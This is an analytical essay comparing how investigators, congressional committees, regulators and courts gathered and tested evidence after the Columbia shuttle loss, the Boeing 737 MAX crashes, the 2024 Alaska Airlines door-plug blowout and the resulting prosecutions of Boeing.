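The board published its report on 26 August 2003, as AIP's *House Science Committee Members React to Shuttle Accident Report* (2003) confirms. Its time to finding was 206 days from the accident, compared with 129 for the Rogers Commission. The board's time is also 206 days when counted from the opening of its inquiry, which began on the day of the accident.

The board had issued two interim recommendations by mid-May, one on inspecting the wing panels and one on photographing every shuttle in orbit. These implied criticism of NASA's practices but didn't deal with money or staff.

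The original 60-day deadline would have fallen at the beginning of April. In mid-May, Gehman still had no hard evidence that the foam had damaged the wing, and engineers weren't due to start firing foam at a replica of the wing's front edge until about 1 June. If Congress and the board had not removed the deadline, the report would probably have come out without a proven physical cause, let alone a decade of budget history.

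### Public testimony and blame

The board held public hearings on ten days between March and June. Witnesses included the head of the shuttle programme, other shuttle managers, engineers and outside experts. But the interviews about what managers had done during the flight stayed private. The public never heard the board question Linda Ham, for example, who chaired the mission management team. Readers can compare witnesses' accounts of the Challenger call, but for Columbia they have only the board's conclusion and the documents it chose to cite.

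That loss matters most when an engineer says a particular manager dismissed a warning. An engineer who said this to the board in confidence could not cite a published statement afterwards, and the manager had no public accusation to answer.

The board also declined to assign formal blame. At the May hearing, Gehman said of the missing satellite pictures that "there is no one person responsible; there are a whole lot of people responsible". Senator John McCain, who chaired the committee, found it "infuriating that no one is responsible", since people, not machines, had made the decisions. The board said somebody else could investigate personal responsibility, and it promised to tell NASA and Congress if it found evidence of a crime or wilful negligence. But NASA employed the managers, and the members of Congress who read the interviews couldn't publish anything that would identify a witness.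 To hold a manager to account in public, a committee would have needed to question the witnesses again.

NASA accepted the findings on 8 September, 13 days after the report came out, according to the House Science Committee's *NASA's Response to the Columbia Report* (2004). The board therefore never had to prove its case against an employer that disputed the facts, which would have been much harder with witnesses it had promised not to name.

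## The House investigation of the Boeing 737 MAX, 2019 to 2020

Boeing, unlike NASA after Columbia, disputed much of what its insiders alleged. One of its new 737 MAX airliners, flown by Lion Air, crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people aboard. Another, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed on 10 March 2019, killing all 157. On both flights a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, flight-control software that automatically pushes the nose down, and the pilots could not regain control. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aircraft makers, had certified the plane in March 2017.

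The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure began investigating three days after the second crash, according to a letter to colleagues from DeFazio and Larsen (2019). Peter DeFazio chaired the committee, and Rick Larsen chaired its aviation subcommittee. Democrats controlled the House at the time.

### What the committee obtained

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure received about 600,000 pages of records, according to its final report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Nearly 550,000 came from Boeing, more than 42,000 from the FAA, and the rest from airlines and others. The committee sent 23 oversight letters, including 12 requests for records, and held five hearings. It also conducted about two dozen official interviews, including transcribed interviews with two former leaders of the MAX programme and a senior FAA official.

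The committee doesn't mention a subpoena in its summary of this evidence or in its closing chapter, where it complains at length about the Department of Transportation, the FAA's parent agency. It's unclear whether DeFazio ever threatened one in private. Boeing's lawyers knew that House committees can issue subpoenas, so the company's cooperation was probably never wholly voluntary. Boeing also needed to get a grounded plane back into service and had little to gain from a public fight over documents.

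The FAA produced records much more slowly than Boeing. The chairs asked it for 13 categories of records on 1 April 2019. In June the FAA reported that 592,915 of its emails mentioned MCAS or the sensors. At the Department of Transportation's suggestion, the committee gave it a list of 13 searches covering 27 current and former officials, but the department never said which searches it had finished. The committee called the response "inexplicably slow". Roger Wicker, the Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, had similar trouble with the department, so the dispute was not just partisan.

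The interviews gave the committee evidence of what people at Boeing had not been told, which records alone could not provide. Michael Teal, the MAX's former chief project engineer, had approved a more powerful version of MCAS in March 2016. He told committee staff that he hadn't known then that it relied on a single sensor or could activate repeatedly. He said he also hadn't known that a Boeing test pilot had once taken more than 10 seconds to respond to it in a simulator, a result the pilot considered catastrophic.

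Teal had moved to another Boeing programme and answered questions in front of Boeing's lawyers. The transcript published by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure lists one in-house lawyer and three from Kirkland & Ellis, as well as staff from the Republican minority. This setting may have made some witnesses more guarded, but Teal still made an embarrassing admission.

### Ed Pierson's warnings about the Renton factory

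Ed Pierson was a senior manager at the factory in Renton, Washington, where Boeing assembled the MAX. On 9 June 2018, as Boeing was raising output from 47 planes a month to 52, Pierson emailed Scott Campbell, who ran the 737 programme. He wrote that 38 unfinished planes stood outside the factory, that the workforce was exhausted, and that schedule pressure was leading employees to bypass established processes. He said he was "hesitant about putting my family on a Boeing airplane" and recommended temporarily stopping the production line.

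Campbell replied the next morning that quality came before schedule and that Boeing was trying to make sure people took time off. He and Pierson met on 18 July. According to Pierson, he told Campbell that the military would stop work in such conditions, and Campbell answered that the military was not a profit-making organisation. Pierson took early retirement in August.

After the Lion Air crash, Pierson wrote to Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, then spoke to a company lawyer, and finally wrote to every board member, none of whom replied. After the second crash, he and his lawyers sent seven letters to the FAA, the National Transportation Safety Board and the transportation secretary. He also contacted the committee, which had set up a whistleblower hotline. At the committee's hearing on 11 December 2019, he described the factory's state in 2018 as "alarming" (Pierson, 2019, *Statement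 of Edward F. Pierson before the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee*).

The hearing led the FAA to interview Pierson and workers at the factory, after Sean Patrick Maloney, a Democrat, and Mark Meadows, a Republican, pressed its administrator to do so. By 11 March 2020 the FAA had interviewed more than a dozen Renton employees and spent three hours with Pierson. He called its response "dangerously slow" and said that by late August it still hadn't contacted the person at the top of the witness list he had given it. The committee reported how many employees the FAA interviewed but not what they said, so the public learned little from the interviews about whether Pierson was right.

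The emails record Pierson's warning and when he sent it, and Campbell's replies show that he read it. Muilenburg confirmed how Boeing responded to the main recommendation when he told the October 2019 hearing that "we did not change the production rate".

The evidence for the conditions Pierson described is weaker. In its chapter on production, the committee relies on his emails and testimony, Boeing's earnings calls and press reports, including one in the Seattle Times that the factory was about 31,000 jobs behind schedule in early September 2018. These sources are consistent with his account, but the chapter cites no overtime records or defect counts from Boeing's files, which would have tested it much better. The committee may never have asked for them, since its inquiry was mainly about the plane's design and certification.

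Pierson is the only source for the remark about profit, and the committee gives no version from Campbell. Muilenburg testified that Boeing had looked into Pierson's concerns and, in some cases, reported back to him, but Pierson told committee staff by email in July 2020 that it never had. The committee plainly believed Pierson, but neither man faced questions from the other's lawyer.

No one proved that problems at the factory contributed to the crashes. Boeing seems to have built both planes shortly after Pierson complained, so it was reasonable to ask. But the committee wrote that there was "no evidence that the specific production issues" he identified had contributed, and Pierson acknowledged that he knew of no particular defect behind either crash. Boeing called any link "completely unfounded", according to Fox Business' *Boeing 737 whistleblower*, and "inconsistent with the facts" that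 investigators had found, according to KIRO 7. Even if Boeing is right, the committee may also be right that managers should have taken Pierson's warning more seriously.

### Pressure on the engineers who acted for the FAA

The FAA lets an aircraft maker's own employees do some certification work on the agency's behalf. During the MAX's certification, these employees were called authorised representatives. Boeing paid them, but they were supposed to represent the FAA's interests. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks on the MAX to Boeing, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

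That same month, Boeing surveyed its representatives about undue pressure. Of the more than 520 people who took part, 39% said they had experienced it, four-fifths of them more than once. While 29% were concerned about consequences if they reported it, 97% understood how to report it and 90% felt comfortable raising it with their managers. When committee members asked Muilenburg about the 39%, he pointed to the 97%. Boeing's chief engineer, John Hamilton, added that the company trained managers in how to treat representatives, and that the FAA had audited and agreed with Boeing's response to the problem.

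The committee got the survey from a whistleblower. It is stronger evidence than one employee's complaint because Boeing collected it for its own use, two years before the first crash. But it measured employees' perceptions, and the committee doesn't say that it covered only those working on the MAX. Respondents also mentioned high workload as a cause of pressure, which is close to a claim about safety resourcing, though survey comments can't show how many more people the work needed.

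The committee had a few figures on resources from Boeing's own files. A July 2012 presentation recorded a cut of 2,000 hours in the testing of the MAX's electronics. Boeing also considered cutting 3,000 hours of flight-test support and 8,000 hours of work on an engineering simulator. The committee's summary of findings doesn't give the original totals, so readers can't tell what proportion of the hours these cuts represented.

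The committee used Boeing's emails and other records to document four cases in which representatives failed to act in the FAA's interests. In 2013, for example, one agreed to a plan to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". At least four representatives knew about the slow response in the simulator, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. Boeing confirmed that it had no record of giving the FAA the internal documents that described the test. In other cases, gaps in the FAA's records leave more doubt about what the FAA was told, although Boeing's files should have held copies of anything its employees sent.

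The documents are good evidence of what the representatives knew, and the survey is good evidence that many felt pressure, but the committee did not establish that the pressure kept them quiet. Its explanation was that no rule required them to pass the information on, and it accepted that their silence did not always break the FAA's regulations or guidance.

### Why a committee could examine both sides

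Unlike the committee, the FAA could inspect Boeing's factory and ground the plane. But many questions after the crashes were about the FAA's own conduct, including whether its managers had overruled their technical experts to please Boeing. In a survey of FAA safety staff in late 2019, 56% of those in the aircraft certification service said that too much outside influence on the agency was affecting safety.

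In January 2019, after the first crash, the FAA began an internal review of its work on MCAS. The draft found that Boeing had complied with the regulations, but the FAA never finished it because it considered the review overtaken by the second crash. The office that wrote the draft was also responsible for overseeing Boeing, so even a finished version could not have settled whether that office had been too deferential. Committee staff had to read the draft remotely, through the FAA's website.

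DeFazio's committee writes aviation law, including the law that lets the FAA delegate certification, so it could investigate both Boeing and the FAA. This let it compare what Boeing's engineers knew with what the FAA learned. In March 2016, Boeing's managers approved the more powerful MCAS, and within hours the company asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the Lion Air crash. An investigator with only one side's records could easily have missed this. The committee left open whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

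### How long it took

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure released preliminary findings on 6 March 2020 (*Nearly One Year After Launching Its Boeing 737 MAX Investigation*, 2020) and its final report on 16 September.

| Counted from | First findings | Final report |
|---|---|---|
| Lion Air crash, 29 October 2018 | 494 days | 688 days |
| Ethiopian Airlines crash, 10 March 2019 | 362 days | 556 days |
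| Opening of the inquiry, 13 March 2019 | 359 days | 553 days |

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure took much longer to report than the Rogers Commission, which took 129 days, or the Columbia board, which took 206. This was partly because the committee didn't open its inquiry until 135 days after the Lion Air crash, when a second plane had crashed. It had held 20 official interviews by the time it published its preliminary report, *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020). But it didn't interview Teal or Keith Leverkuhn, the MAX programme's former general manager, until May 2020, so it published its first findings before questioning two of the people most responsible for the plane.

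### A report by one party

Democratic staff wrote both reports for DeFazio and Larsen. Republican leaders responded that the preliminary findings contained nothing new, according to Bloomberg's *Lawmakers Rip Boeing and FAA for Roles in Flawed Max*. The complaint is partly fair, since journalists and several expert reviews had already reported much of the material, but it doesn't show that any of the findings were wrong. WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures for deadly 737 Max plane* also found little new information in the final report, but said it appeared to be the most comprehensive account of Boeing's and the FAA's roles.

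One-party authorship matters most for the committee's conclusions about motives, such as its view that Boeing put schedule before safety, and less for the underlying facts. Minority staff attended Teal's interview, and the committee published its interview transcripts and many documents, so readers can check much more than they could after Columbia. But the footnotes describe many of Boeing's emails and presentations only as "on file with the Committee", so readers have to trust the majority's staff about those.

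Boeing could respond but could not cross-examine anyone. In written answers after the October 2019 hearing, it said that MCAS had relied on "well-accepted, industry-wide assumptions" about how quickly pilots would react. The committee replied in its report that Boeing's own simulator test had contradicted those assumptions in 2012. At a trial, Boeing could have called engineers to argue that one slow response didn't disprove the assumptions. Leverkuhn told committee staff that he still considered the MAX's development a success, but Boeing made changes, including a permanent safety committee on its board and a rule that engineers report to the chief engineer.

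The committee had no power to penalize Boeing for anything it found. It complained that the FAA had done nothing to hold Boeing accountable for delivering planes with a cockpit alert that the company knew didn't work. The Justice Department later prosecuted Boeing for fraud.

### The 2020 certification law

The committee could help change the law, and the chairs had announced plans for legislation when they released the preliminary findings. The committee's senior Republicans co-sponsored the House bill, so the parties agreed on a remedy even though only the Democrats had written the report. Congress passed a version of the bill as the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, part of a large spending package that became law on 27 December 2020.

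The act makes it unlawful for supervisors at manufacturers of large airliners to interfere with employees who do certification work for the FAA. This addresses the pressure that Boeing's representatives reported in 2016. Manufacturers must also disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of systems that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command. A representative who knows of a problem with such a system can therefore no longer assume that nobody has to report it. The act extends federal protection against retaliation to employees of aircraft manufacturers and their suppliers.

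## The safety board, the FAA and the Senate after the 2024 door-plug blowout

On 5 January 2024, three years after Congress passed that law, a door plug blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX six minutes after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. A door plug is a panel that fills an opening some airlines use for an extra exit. Eight people had minor injuries, and the pilots landed safely. According to the NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), the four bolts that stop the plug from sliding upwards were missing when Boeing delivered the plane about three months before the accident. Boeing had assembled the plane at Renton, the factory Ed Pierson complained about in 2018.

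The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) was soon looking for the cause of the accident, while the FAA checked whether Boeing had broken manufacturing rules. At the same time, the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations examined an engineer's claims about two other Boeing planes, the 787 and the 777. Workers at Renton worried about poorly trained new colleagues, staff shortages and pressure to meet deadlines.

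### The safety board's bargain with Boeing

Title 49 of the U.S. Code lets the NTSB hold hearings, put witnesses under oath and subpoena people and records. Like a regulator, the board has to go to court if someone refuses to comply.

In practice the board relies heavily on cooperation, because it has only about 400 employees. The NTSB's *The Party System* describes how the board invites organisations with useful expertise to join an investigation as "parties". The FAA is a party by law. In the door-plug case the others were Boeing, Alaska Airlines, the fuselage maker Spirit AeroSystems and three unions, including the machinists' union. Parties may not send lawyers or insurers' representatives. They help to gather facts and can propose findings, but according to the form that the NTSB gives parties, the board's staff do the analysis on their own.

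A manufacturer therefore helps collect evidence about its own mistakes. This is uncomfortable, but outsiders would have struggled to navigate Boeing's production records without its help. The machinists' union gave the board a second party that knew how the factory worked.

Under another section of the U.S. Code's *Title 49*, nobody may use any part of a board report as evidence in a suit for damages over something the report mentions. The eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, defines the report covered by the ban as the one that contains the board's determinations. The rule presumably makes companies more willing to cooperate. An injured passenger can't rely on the board's conclusions in court, but can still try to prove the same facts with other evidence.

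### The missing record and the missing names

In September 2023, Boeing workers found damaged rivets beside the plug, and somebody opened it so that Spirit's mechanics could replace them. Boeing's procedures required a removal record, which would have listed the steps for reinstalling the bolts and required an inspection afterwards. The NTSB wanted that record and the names of anyone who might have done the work.

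Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the board, told the Senate Commerce Committee on 6 March 2024 that Boeing had supplied neither. She said Boeing had not even named the 25 people on its door team, which she called "absurd" two months after the accident, Good Morning America reported. Boeing said the same day that it had provided names early on, including those of door specialists, according to AviationPros' *Sen. Cantwell to Boeing*. Both statements could be true, since Boeing could have named some specialists without naming the whole team. Maria Cantwell, the committee's chair, wrote to Boeing calling for full and immediate cooperation, according to the committee's *Cantwell to Boeing*.

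A subpoena could have produced the names but not the removal record. Boeing searched its systems and found no sign that anyone had created one. Investigators had to work out what happened from emails, text messages, timecards, photographs and logs of who had badged into the fuselage. One photograph, sent at about 6:39 pm on 19 September 2023, showed the plug closed with no bolts in the three visible places. Factory video might have shown who closed it, but Boeing kept recordings for only 30 days.

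The NTSB interviewed 17 people from Boeing's 737 production line and collected written statements from others. None said they knew who had opened or closed the plug, and the board still couldn't identify those responsible when it met to adopt its findings in June 2025, according to Good Morning America. Subpoenaing witnesses doesn't establish whether they have forgotten, never knew or are afraid to say.

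Fear is a plausible explanation for the silence. A door team leader told investigators that he felt exposed to reprisals as Boeing tried to find out who had been involved, and the board acknowledged that such a climate might keep someone quiet. Promising witnesses confidentiality, as the Columbia board did, might have helped, but outsiders would then have seen less of the evidence.

At a press briefing on 25 June 2024, Elizabeth Lund, Boeing's senior vice-president of quality, said "we know the move crew closed the plug", meaning the workers who prepare planes to leave the factory. Parties to an investigation may not release investigative information without the board's permission. Two days later the board cut off Boeing's access to the information its investigation was producing and said it would subpoena the company to appear at a hearing in August, according to the NTSB's *Boeing Sanctioned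 for Sharing Non-Public Investigative Information With Media* (2024). Boeing kept its duties as a party but lost the right to question other participants at the hearing.

A letter from the NTSB (2024) to Boeing's chief executive, David Calhoun, shows that the board had considered removing Boeing from the investigation altogether. According to ABC News' *US sanctions Boeing for sharing information about 737 Max 9 investigation*, the board has no power to fine anyone and may have wanted to keep the expertise of Boeing's employees.

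At the sworn hearing on 6 and 7 August, Lund again said she believed the move crew had closed the plug, a claim Boeing had given reporters as fact. After going through the timeline with questioners who knew the evidence, she agreed that the interviews did not identify who had closed it.

### Training, staffing and pressure

On 6 February 2024, 32 days after the accident, the NTSB published a preliminary report with its first finding, that the bolts had been missing. A timeline from Miami University Libraries gives the same date. The board adopted its final report on 24 June 2025, 536 days after the accident. It had learned of the accident the evening it happened and begun work then, so both counts also measure the time from the opening of the inquiry.

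The evidence supported the complaint about training. The door team had 24 members. The one who usually opened door plugs had about 25 years' experience of 737 doors, but he was on leave on both relevant days. The four other members the NTSB interviewed had less than two years' experience with those doors and had never opened a plug. Boeing kept no list of the tasks they had to learn and no record of their on-the-job training. After the pandemic it had hired many people with no manufacturing background without assessing the risks. The head of the 737 programme estimated that the share of employees with more than ten years' experience had fallen from about half to 25 or 30% in a decade.

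By early 2023, experienced workers were telling Boeing that newer ones needed more training. Between January 2019 and April 2024, employees also filed 35 internal reports about the procedure for removing parts, which had more than 50 pages of instructions. The NTSB supported these concerns by citing inadequate training, guidance and oversight in its statement of the accident's probable cause.

Some workers described problems caused by staff shortages, but none of the safety board's 35 findings addresses whether Boeing had enough mechanics or quality inspectors. No inspector checked the plug after it was closed because there was no removal record to show that a check was needed. Extra inspectors would not necessarily have changed this.

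The board could not settle the claim about pressure. Several of the people it interviewed mentioned pressure, but most considered it a normal part of the job, and none said anyone had pushed them to do work beyond their abilities. A few feared reprisals for raising concerns. An expert panel set up under the 2020 certification law had heard similar worries about retaliation, but it studied Boeing's certification unit rather than the factory floor.

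The NTSB thought its sample was too small to draw conclusions from, so it designed a survey of Boeing employees and planned to launch it on 1 October 2024. The machinists went on strike about two weeks before that date and stayed out for seven weeks. In December the board abandoned the survey because it decided the answers would no longer describe the factory as it had been in September 2023. The board deserves credit for publishing a formal finding that it couldn't assess whether "adverse pressure existed on the production line". But it had planned to launch the survey almost nine months after the accident. An earlier survey would have avoided the strike and relied less on workers' memories.

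### The FAA investigates Boeing, and others investigate the FAA

The FAA acted fastest, because it could ground planes before anyone knew the cause. On 6 January it ordered airlines to stop flying 737-9s with door plugs, 171 planes in all, until they had inspected them. Airlines finished all but four of the inspections by the end of the month, and every plane they inspected had its door-plug bolts. The results were reassuring about the other planes in service but couldn't explain what had gone wrong at Renton.

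The FAA also has stronger powers over a manufacturer than the safety board does. It audits factories, and under the U.S. Code, officials it designates can hold hearings and subpoena witnesses. After the blowout, it audited the 737 production line and reported problems with manufacturing process control, parts handling and storage, and product control. It put more inspectors in the factories and stopped Boeing from expanding 737 MAX production. Boeing was building about 30 to 38 of its 737s a month and wanted to return to about 52, its earlier rate, so the cap probably put more pressure on it than a fine would have. Daleo reports in *Boeing Quietly Paid $3.1M Fine Related to 2024 Door Plug Incident* that the FAA has since lifted some of the limits.

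On 12 September 2025 the FAA proposed fines of $3,139,319, the most the law allowed, for violations that included hundreds of breaches of quality rules at Boeing and Spirit (FAA, 2025). It also alleged that a Boeing employee pressed a colleague who did certification work for the agency to approve a 737 MAX so that the company could meet its delivery schedule, even though the colleague had determined that the plane didn't meet the standards (WCCB Charlotte, *FAA seeks $3.1 million in fines from Boeing over safety violations*).

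This single case can't show how common such pressure was, but it is more specific than anything the safety board established. It resembles what Boeing's representatives had reported in the company's 2016 survey. In August 2020 the FAA (2020) had proposed $1.25 million in penalties, partly over undue pressure on such representatives in South Carolina.

It is hard to say how long the FAA took to reach a finding. The agency proposed the fines 616 days after the blowout, but a proposed penalty is an allegation. Boeing paid, according to Daleo, so apparently nobody tested the evidence at a hearing. The FAA had reported its audit results in 2024, but it treats audit results as allegations too until it and the company agree on a resolution.

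After the accident, the FAA's administrator encouraged whistleblowers to come forward, and the NTSB reported that the FAA investigated every complaint. That sounds better than the response Pierson described in 2020, but the public can't tell from it how many of the complaints were right.

The harder problem was that the FAA's own work was in question. When Boeing built the Alaska plane, 23 FAA inspectors and 11 engineers oversaw the company's production, and five of the inspectors were assigned to the 737. In the year to September 2023, inspectors recorded 68 alleged violations at Renton. None referred to the parts-removal procedure, although it had come up in 16 compliance cases since 2018 and the FAA had accepted each of Boeing's attempts to fix it. The FAA can't impartially judge an insider's claim that the government had too few inspectors in the factory, just as it couldn't impartially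 review its own work on MCAS, so outsiders would have little reason to trust a denial.

The NTSB was in a better position to judge. Although the FAA was a party to the investigation, the board named the agency's ineffective surveillance and audit planning as a contributing cause. Homendy said that the safety deficiencies "should have been evident" to both Boeing and the FAA, according to CBS News. The board mostly criticized the FAA's methods. The agency's risk rating for factories gave so much weight to size and output that Boeing's main plants would always be rated high risk. The inspectors the NTSB interviewed didn't know how the system chose what they should look at. The agency also usually destroyed its enforcement records after five years, which made recurring faults harder to spot.

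Todd Inman, a member of the board, wrote in a separate statement that the FAA had not provided enough inspectors to cover every shift at the factory. The board as a whole made no finding that the FAA had too few. Inman's point could be important because somebody closed the plug during the second shift, when no one from the door team was on duty, but nobody showed that an FAA inspector on that shift would have noticed the plug. The FAA began hiring more than 15 additional inspectors after the accident, which suggests it also thought it needed more.

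The Transportation Department's inspector general published similar criticisms of the FAA's audits on 9 October 2024, about nine months after the blowout. Peter DeFazio and other House members had requested this review in 2021, and it began in July 2022, so the accident did not prompt it.

### Sam Salehpour's claims about the 787 and 777

Sam Salehpour's claims were about different planes, so the door-plug investigation did not cover them. Salehpour, a quality engineer with 17 years at Boeing, testified to the Senate subcommittee on 17 April 2024 (*Written Testimony of Sam Salehpour*, 2024). He said that Boeing's own data showed it was taking shortcuts in assembling the 787, and that using too much force to join sections of the fuselage could weaken the carbon-composite material (The News Courier, *Boeing put under Senate scrutiny over safety culture*). He warned that defects in the 787 and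 777 could cause a plane to break apart in flight (Axios, *Boeing whistleblower takes aircraft flaw allegations to Senate investigators*, 2024).

Salehpour also said he had seen people jumping on pieces of a plane to make them line up. He compared the effect on the parts to bending a paper clip, which survives a few bends and then snaps. He also cited a figure from inspection documents, which Fortune (2024) reported as 98.7% of 29 inspected 787s having gaps larger than the specifications allowed. That can't be a percentage of planes, since 28 of 29 is 96.6% and 29 of 29 is 100%. It probably refers to individual gaps or measurements. If so, readers would also need to know how many there were and how far they exceeded the limit.

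He also testified that Boeing managers ignored his warnings and moved him from the 787 to the 777, and that his boss asked whether he was "in or out". Senator Josh Hawley's *‘This is Hell’* (2024) describes his account as one of repeated retaliation. Emails and personnel files could help test these claims.

The subcommittee's Democratic chairman, Richard Blumenthal, and its senior Republican, Ron Johnson, asked Boeing for six years of manufacturing records, according to Fortune. They also summoned Calhoun, who testified on 18 June. The four witnesses listed for the April hearing were Salehpour, Pierson and two outside technical experts, and none represented Boeing. Senators could hear Salehpour's claims and later question Calhoun about them, but no Boeing engineer who disagreed with Salehpour was there to go through the measurements.

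The Senate subcommittee does not appear to have published a final report by December 2026, so the time it took to reach a finding can't be measured. It is also unclear how many of the requested records Boeing handed over. The hearings put allegations about shortcuts and retaliation on the public record without establishing whether they were true.

Salehpour's structural claim was especially hard for senators to test. They could have compared his figures with Boeing's inspection records, but working out whether the gaps would shorten a plane's life takes engineering analysis and probably inspections of older aircraft. The FAA had the authority and technical staff to do this. Salehpour had sent it documents, and it was investigating Boeing's manufacturing when he testified, but it is unclear what the FAA concluded about the 787's gaps.

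Boeing continued to defend the 787 after the hearing, according to Istanbul Airport Assist Me, an airport-services website. Witnesses at the hearing criticised the FAA for relying too much on companies like Boeing, so they might not have accepted an FAA decision to clear the plane.

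## Courts and prosecutors in the Boeing cases

Boeing also faced cases brought by federal prosecutors, its own shareholders and a former quality manager, John Barnett. These cases came with the strongest powers to compel evidence, but only one judge heard evidence about why the two 737 MAX planes crashed, and he ruled almost four years after the first crash. Deals ended the criminal case and the shareholder suit before trial, and Barnett died before his complaint reached a hearing.

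### What Boeing admitted in 2021

Federal prosecutors can investigate through a grand jury, a panel of citizens that decides in secret whether there is enough evidence to charge someone. It can subpoena documents and witnesses without first showing that a crime probably happened. Witnesses testify under oath without their own lawyer in the room. But prosecutors and jurors generally may not reveal what a witness said, and a grand jury normally publishes a charge rather than an account of events. If the case never reaches trial, most of the evidence stays in the prosecutors' files.

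The Justice Department began investigating Boeing around the time of the second crash, in March 2019. According to the department's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* with Boeing, the company's response "frustrated" the investigation for the first six months. Boeing then began pointing prosecutors to important documents and witnesses.

On 7 January 2021, 801 days after the Lion Air crash, the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States and filed a deferred prosecution agreement the same day. Under such an agreement, prosecutors hold off pursuing the charge for a set period, three years in this case, and drop it if the company keeps its promises. Boeing agreed to pay just over $2.5 billion, mostly to airlines. The criminal penalty was $243.6 million, which matched Boeing's estimate of what it had saved by avoiding simulator training for MAX pilots.

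Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decides how much training pilots need. The company had changed MCAS, the software involved in both crashes, so that it could activate at low speeds, including during takeoff and landing. The technical pilots hid this from the group, which then approved training that airline pilots could complete on a tablet in a few hours.

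Boeing accepted the agreed statement of facts as true and promised never to contradict it in public or dispute it if the prosecution resumed. But the statement covered only what prosecutors and Boeing had chosen to include, which was the deception of one part of the FAA about one system. It didn't cover Ed Pierson's complaints about the Renton factory or the pressure that Boeing's certification engineers had reported in 2016.

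Prosecutors also wrote that the misconduct was not pervasive and that senior management had not facilitated it, and they gave this as a reason for not imposing an independent monitor. Law360's *DOJ Tells Judge Boeing Plea Is The Best The Govt Could Do* (2024) reports that Paul Cassell, a lawyer for some of the victims' families, later objected that the government had blamed "some midlevel test pilots" for a conspiracy that involved top management. The prosecutors had seen far more evidence than Cassell, and they noted that other Boeing employees had told different FAA officials about the change to MCAS. But nobody tested the prosecutors' conclusion in court, and neither party to the agreement had any reason to argue the case against senior managers.

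### The acquittal of Mark Forkner

The agreement didn't protect individuals from prosecution or stop them from disputing Boeing's version of events. In October 2021 prosecutors obtained an indictment of Mark Forkner, Boeing's former chief technical pilot for the MAX. A jury in Fort Worth acquitted him of four counts of wire fraud on 23 March 2022.

Boeing had admitted that two of its pilots deceived the FAA, but Forkner, the only one to stand trial, was found not guilty. His central defence was that he was a scapegoat for much wider failures in Boeing's culture. The jurors may have agreed, or they may have doubted that he intended to defraud anyone. American juries don't explain acquittals, and an acquittal means only that prosecutors failed to prove the charge beyond reasonable doubt. The verdict didn't cancel Boeing's admission, because Forkner faced different charges and had made no admission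 of his own.

### The one finding about the crashes

The victims' families had no part in negotiating the 2021 agreement. In February 2020, a representative of some families asked the Justice Department whether Boeing was under criminal investigation. The department wrongly said it was not, and later blamed an internal miscommunication. The families went to court under the Crime Victims' Rights Act, which entitles victims to confer with prosecutors. The department argued that the people killed were not victims of the crime it had charged, which was defrauding the FAA.

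Judge Reed O'Connor therefore had to decide whether the fraud had caused the deaths. He heard evidence on two days in August 2022, including testimony from two aviation experts, and ruled on 21 October that "without Boeing's fraud the crashes would not have occurred". In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Second Memorandum Opinion & Order* (2022), he reasoned that if the FAA group had known the truth, it would have required simulator training and described MCAS in its report on the plane. Regulators and airlines abroad would have followed the FAA, as they usually do. The pilots on both flights would then have known how to switch off the automatic nose-down movement, and could have landed safely.

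Some of this rested on past events as well as prediction. The FAA required simulator training once it understood MCAS. An earlier crew had survived the same malfunction on the same Lion Air plane, with help from a third pilot on board.

The government replied that the Lion Air plane had a badly installed sensor and maintenance problems, and that pilots everywhere had heard about MCAS by the second crash. O'Connor accepted that a crash can have several causes. He found that Boeing's employees had continued to mislead the FAA after the first crash, so the warnings pilots received before the second were incomplete.

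O'Connor's finding on causation deserves more weight than an allegation or an admission, because Boeing and the government could both have challenged the evidence. But they disputed only the legal conclusions and offered no contrary evidence, whereas Boeing would probably have called its own experts at a criminal trial. O'Connor also started from the facts Boeing had admitted, and he needed to find only that causation was more likely than not.

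O'Connor's ruling came 1,453 days after the Lion Air crash, 652 days after the department filed the charge, and more than two and a half years after the House committee's first findings. It arose from a dispute over whether the families counted as victims. If the department had accepted them as victims from the start, O'Connor would have had no reason to hold the hearing.

In February 2023 he held that prosecutors had violated the families' rights by failing to confer with them, but that they had made a legal error and had not acted in bad faith. He also held that he had no power to change the agreement.

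### The breach and the dismissal

The door plug blew out of the Alaska Airlines plane two days before the agreement's three-year term ended in January 2024. On 14 May the department notified O'Connor that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to put in place an adequate programme to prevent and detect fraud, according to the case history in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*. The agreement left that decision entirely to prosecutors, so they didn't have to prove the breach to anyone. Boeing (2024) said in a court filing that it could argue it had complied if the case were contested.

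Prosecutors wrote in an attachment to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025) that Boeing had found a danger in its own assessments between 2021 and 2023. Out-of-sequence work (assembly jobs finished or corrected later than planned) could lead the company to deliver a plane that was not fit to fly. Prosecutors said senior executives had nevertheless put moving planes through the factories ahead of reducing such work.

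This allegation is the closest the criminal case came to Pierson's complaint about schedule pressure. It is serious, and the prosecutors who made it had access to Boeing's files, but Boeing did not admit it. The parties stipulated that the views in the attachment were the prosecutors'. Boeing's admissions, which concerned MCAS, were in a separate attachment.

The breach allowed prosecutors to reopen the case, and in July 2024 Boeing agreed to plead guilty to the original charge. The U.S. Department of Justice called it the most serious offence it could readily prove. A plea would have produced a conviction but little new information. Law360 reported that Adrian Vuckovich, a lawyer for another group of families, called the deal "a recap of the deferred prosecution agreement".

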